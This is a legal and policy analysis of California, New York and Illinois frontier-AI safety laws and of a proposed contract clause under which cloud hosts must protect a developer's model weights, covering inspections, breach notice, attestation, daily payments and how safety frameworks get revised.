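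| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit rules a year later |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, plus a state agency for registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
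| False statements about following the framework | Punishable, unless reasonable and in good faith | Punishable | Punishable, with a good-faith exception |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance | No | No | Yes |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a cloud company that only runs someone else's model is not that model's developer. The definition also depends on how much computing power the person itself used, so a partner that lightly adapts a finished model would probably not become a developer. New York's definition also depends on who trained the model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws materially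 identical.

The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts towards the $500 million, but the affiliates don't acquire duties of their own. In California, an affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that major investors might count. Amazon's stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic would hardly amount to control, and Anthropic earns far more than $500 million on its own. The definition matters more for a joint venture that trains its own frontier model. If one developer controls the venture, that developer's revenue makes the venture "large" from the start. If two companies own half each and neither controls it, the venture might escape most of the law until its own revenue passes $500 million.

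None of the three laws seems to impose duties on hosts or contractors as such. California's whistleblower protection also excludes contractors, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer's employee who reports a serious danger is protected from retaliation, but a contractor's data-centre technician who reports that someone has disabled the alarms would have to rely on other laws. The laws also barely cover outside testing. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report before sending an unfiltered model to a tester.

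California requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer can face a penalty for lying about its compliance or for failing to follow the framework, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which covers a host's staff whether or not they count as insiders. But the law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. A developer whose framework includes a specific control at every data centre has to make sure its host applies it, while a promise of only "industry-standard protection" is much harder to break.

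The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, and the attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty so far. Bad publicity may matter more, since a developer that sells to banks and governments won't want a state to accuse it of lying about security.

Illinois's law could change hosting contracts the most. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its requirement that an independent outside auditor check whether a developer is complying with the law, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. If a developer says its model weights are kept in guarded buildings, the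 auditor will want evidence from those buildings. If the hosting contract doesn't let the auditor in, the developer will have little to show except the host's assurances. Developers that renew hosting contracts before 2028 should therefore ask for auditor access when they do.

### A clause for a developer and its cloud host

A clause that filled these gaps could have eight terms:

1. The host applies the controls listed in a schedule at every site where it stores or runs the weights.
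2. The clause covers every company that holds the weights or their key, can read users' prompts, or can reach the machines without an escort.
3. The host gets the developer's written approval before using such a company, binds it to the same terms, including this one, and answers for its failures.
4. The host logs every access to the weights and sends the developer a copy of the log as it is written. The developer releases the key only to registered machines that pass attestation.
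5. A company that suspects a breach, or finds that a control is missing, tells both the host and the developer within 24 hours.
6. An inspector whom both sides accept must visit every site at least once a year, and may arrive unannounced.
7. The developer may withhold the key from a site that lacks a control, and does not pay for the capacity it loses.
8. The developer and a named independent body may each enforce these terms against any company the clause covers, including for a fixed daily payment.

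The first term follows the main defence security clause, which relies on a fixed list of 110 requirements. A developer could base its own list on the EU code. The weakness of a fixed list is that the host will sometimes want to replace a control with one of its own. The code allows this if the replacement achieves the same objective, but the developer has to justify it. Under the contract, the inspector should decide whether a replacement is acceptable, because the host would choose the cheapest option and the developer might insist on its own design without good reason.

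The trigger works like CMMC, where a subcontractor's required level depends on the information it handles. But it could cover too many companies, such as a cleaning contractor with a pass to the server hall. The host can avoid that by escorting the cleaners, which would be good practice anyway.

Prior approval and the host's responsibility for its subcontractors come from Article 28 of the GDPR. Hosting contracts usually cap the supplier's liability, and a cap of $100 million would be small compared with the value of a leading model's weights. The developer should ask for a higher cap for this clause alone, though it probably won't get unlimited liability.

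Registered machines and attestation implement part of the EU code's list. But attestation can't show who is physically near the machine, and a host's log won't record an undetected intruder.

The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the 72 hours in the defence clause. Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, after becoming aware of its model's involvement. California gives it 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, though stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. Because both periods start when the developer finds out, a host that keeps quiet doesn't make the developer miss either deadline, but it does leave the developer unaware of the theft. A contractual deadline helps only if the data centre notices the breach, and the news can still travel slowly after that. If the data centre takes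 72 hours to tell the host and the host takes another 72 to tell the developer, six days have passed, so the data centre should tell both at once.

The inspection term is close to the GDPR's right of audit, with two changes prompted by the supplier codes. Walmart had a right to inspect factories but no duty to do so, so this term says the inspector "must" visit. Auditors also recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid them or already knew them, so the developer should pay and the inspector's staff should change every few years. Even so, a site would have plenty of time to relax its controls between yearly visits.

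Anthropic already withholds models from testers that don't accept its security practices. Withholding them from a host could hurt the developer more, because closing a site means slower service and lost sales. The term therefore applies site by site and stops the developer's payments for any closed site. A host would strongly resist losing those payments, since long-term payment commitments finance its data centres.

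The last term uses England's third-party rights law to let the developer sue a subcontractor directly. The independent body has a role like that of the unions in the Bangladesh Accord. It would need money, technical staff and the inspector's reports to be useful. The host's lawyers would probably try to remove the body from the contract before anything else.

### When the host moves the model to another data centre

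Suppose the schedule forbids anyone from entering a server hall alone. When demand for the model rises quickly, the host rents space for 2,000 servers from a smaller data-centre company that lets technicians work alone at night.

Without the clause, the developer may not learn of the move. Its framework promises the two-person rule at every site, so the developer is no longer complying with the framework and could face a penalty in California. It might also breach Article 55 if the site's protection is inadequate. Its public statement about the rule is now false, although the developer has a defence if it reasonably believed what the host told it. The two companies that caused the problem have not broken either law.

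With the clause, the host has to get the developer's approval first. The developer asks to see the site's entry rules, finds the gap, and refuses approval until the data-centre company puts a second technician on the night shift. This would be the usual and cheapest outcome, and it would not require a lawyer.

A host in a hurry might not ask. If it fills the site with new servers, their processors will not be on the register, so the developer's system will not release the key to them. But if the host moves registered servers from one of its own buildings, the hardware and software will pass attestation as before. Only a person can then discover the problem, perhaps a technician who reports the missing control or an inspector who visits at night. Suppose an inspector finds it after 120 days.

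The developer stops renewing the site's keys. If keys last 24 hours, the servers there stop running the model within a day, and users' requests go to other sites. The developer can require the host to fix the site or stop using it. If the host included the clause in its contract with the data-centre company, the developer can also enforce it directly against that company. Otherwise, the developer can claim only against the host, which promised to include the clause and to answer for the company's failures.

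Nobody is known to have stolen anything, so the developer would struggle to prove a loss, which is why the clause includes a fixed daily payment. Suppose the cheaper site saves the host $40 per server per day, or $9.6 million over the 120 days (2,000 × 120 × $40). A payment of $50 per server per day, or $12 million in total, should deter a host that is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is only 50%, the expected cost falls to $6 million and the host still gains by cheating, so the payment would have to exceed $80 per server per day.

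A court may refuse to enforce a payment that is too high. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a fixed sum is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Under an older test, the House of Lords in *Dunlop v New Garage* (1914) enforced a payment of £5 a tyre against a dealer that had signed with Dunlop directly, although the loss from one discounted tyre was hard to calculate. Protecting a dangerous model from theft is surely as legitimate an interest as maintaining tyre prices, so $80 a day per server would probably be enforceable in England.

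### Commitments too vague to pass on

Many safety commitments are so vague that a claim for breach would fail before the question of payment arose. A host can't tell whether it has made weights "highly protected", and even the EU code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". The developer has to turn each phrase into something an inspector can check, such as how many people may open a server cabinet or how soon an alarm must go off.

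A host can pass every check and still have poor security. For example, it might ban lone visitors to the server hall but leave a side door unlocked. The contract can reduce this risk by specifying the kinds of attackers the controls are meant to stop and letting the inspector demand an extra measure if one of them could clearly get in. A host will want a limit on such demands. For high-risk systems, Schnurr suggests that a customer may ask more of a supplier the more the supplier's contribution affects the risk. The same limit would work here.

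The developer should still decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and would ask the host only for the information it needs.

### Which version of the framework applies

Anthropic's frequent rewrites of its Responsible Scaling Policy show why a hosting contract can't simply refer to the developer's framework. A fixed version soon goes out of date, but citing the framework "as amended" lets the developer change the host's duties without the host's consent. The developer could even end the host's duty to apply a control by deleting that control from the framework because it is expensive.

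Copying the controls into a schedule avoids both problems at first, but the schedule will also go out of date, so the contract needs one rule for tightening controls and another for weakening them. The developer could propose stricter controls twice a year, with 90 days' notice, and pay any cost above an agreed amount. The host could ask the inspector to reject a control that is impractical. An urgent change, such as a fix for a newly discovered flaw, would apply at once but lapse after 30 days unless the inspector confirmed it. The two companies would need the independent body's consent to weaken a control. English law already often requires the parties to a contract to get a third-party beneficiary's consent before they reduce its rights.

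The AI laws make changes to a developer's safety framework easier to track. The EU code requires a version number, a date and a changelog that explains each update. Under the code, the framework should also stay at least state of the art. California requires a large developer to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, but sets no minimum standard, so a developer can weaken its framework and explain why afterwards. A contract with a fixed minimum would be stricter than California law on this point. It would also still apply if Congress overrode the state laws, as some members have proposed.

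### Confidentiality and the shortage of hosts

A cloud company may be unwilling to let a competitor's engineers into buildings that also hold other customers' data. Schnurr proposes that a supplier publish general facts, give more sensitive ones to its customer under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted private expert. Similarly, a hosting contract could have an outside inspector tell the developer only which controls passed and which failed, with more detail if a failure put the model weights at risk.

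Confidentiality terms should always allow disclosure to regulators and the auditors that the law requires. Under the EU code, developers are asked to give the AI Office any reports from outside security reviews, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A badly drafted hosting contract could therefore keep an alarming inspection report from the regulator that could act on it. The code has a stricter rule for outside evaluators who study a model after its release: a developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A contract could set the same limit for an inspector's public summary.

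A shortage of hosts is harder to solve through contract drafting, especially once a developer has committed to years of payments. Still, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have promised similar controls for their own most capable models under the EU code, so they can't easily argue that the controls are impossible. If several developers asked for the same contract schedule, a host could satisfy them all with one inspection, though the developers would need advice on competition law before agreeing on terms together.

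Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses if their duties to share information are uncertain or excessive. The large cloud providers earn too much from frontier models to withdraw, but a smaller host might, which would leave developers with even less choice.

### A developer that does not want to enforce

The most serious difficulty is that a developer may prefer not to find a problem. Closing a site costs it sales, an inspection report could become evidence against it, and the host may also be an investor. California's exception for honest and reasonable statements gives the developer some reason to check, because one that never looked would struggle to prove its confidence was reasonable. But the exception only covers statements, and the state would have to learn of the problem first. Members of the public can't sue under the Illinois law, according to McDermott's *Illinois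 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

The draft clause therefore requires inspections every year, whether or not the developer asks for them. The independent body receives the results and can claim the daily payment if the developer does nothing. The payment should go towards fixing security or to the body itself, because a developer that received it could quietly waive it in exchange for cheaper computing. The clause should also forbid retaliation against a host's employees and contractors who report a missing control, since California's law doesn't protect them.

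A developer that doesn't want to enforce a clause like this probably won't sign one either. Someone else would have to insist on it, such as a government buying the model, an insurer or a legislature. A legislature could add a version of the GDPR's Article 28 to the rules for the most capable models. A developer could then place its weights only with a host that had accepted prescribed terms, and the host would have to repeat them in its own subcontracts. The terms should be short, because a detailed list in a statute would go out of date even faster than one in a contract. They could require approval of subcontractors, prompt notice of incidents, access for an independent inspector and deletion of the weights when the contract ends, and leave the technical controls to the contract's schedule. This would add some cost for smaller hosts, but few of them hold a frontier model's weights, and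 thieves would probably target those few first.
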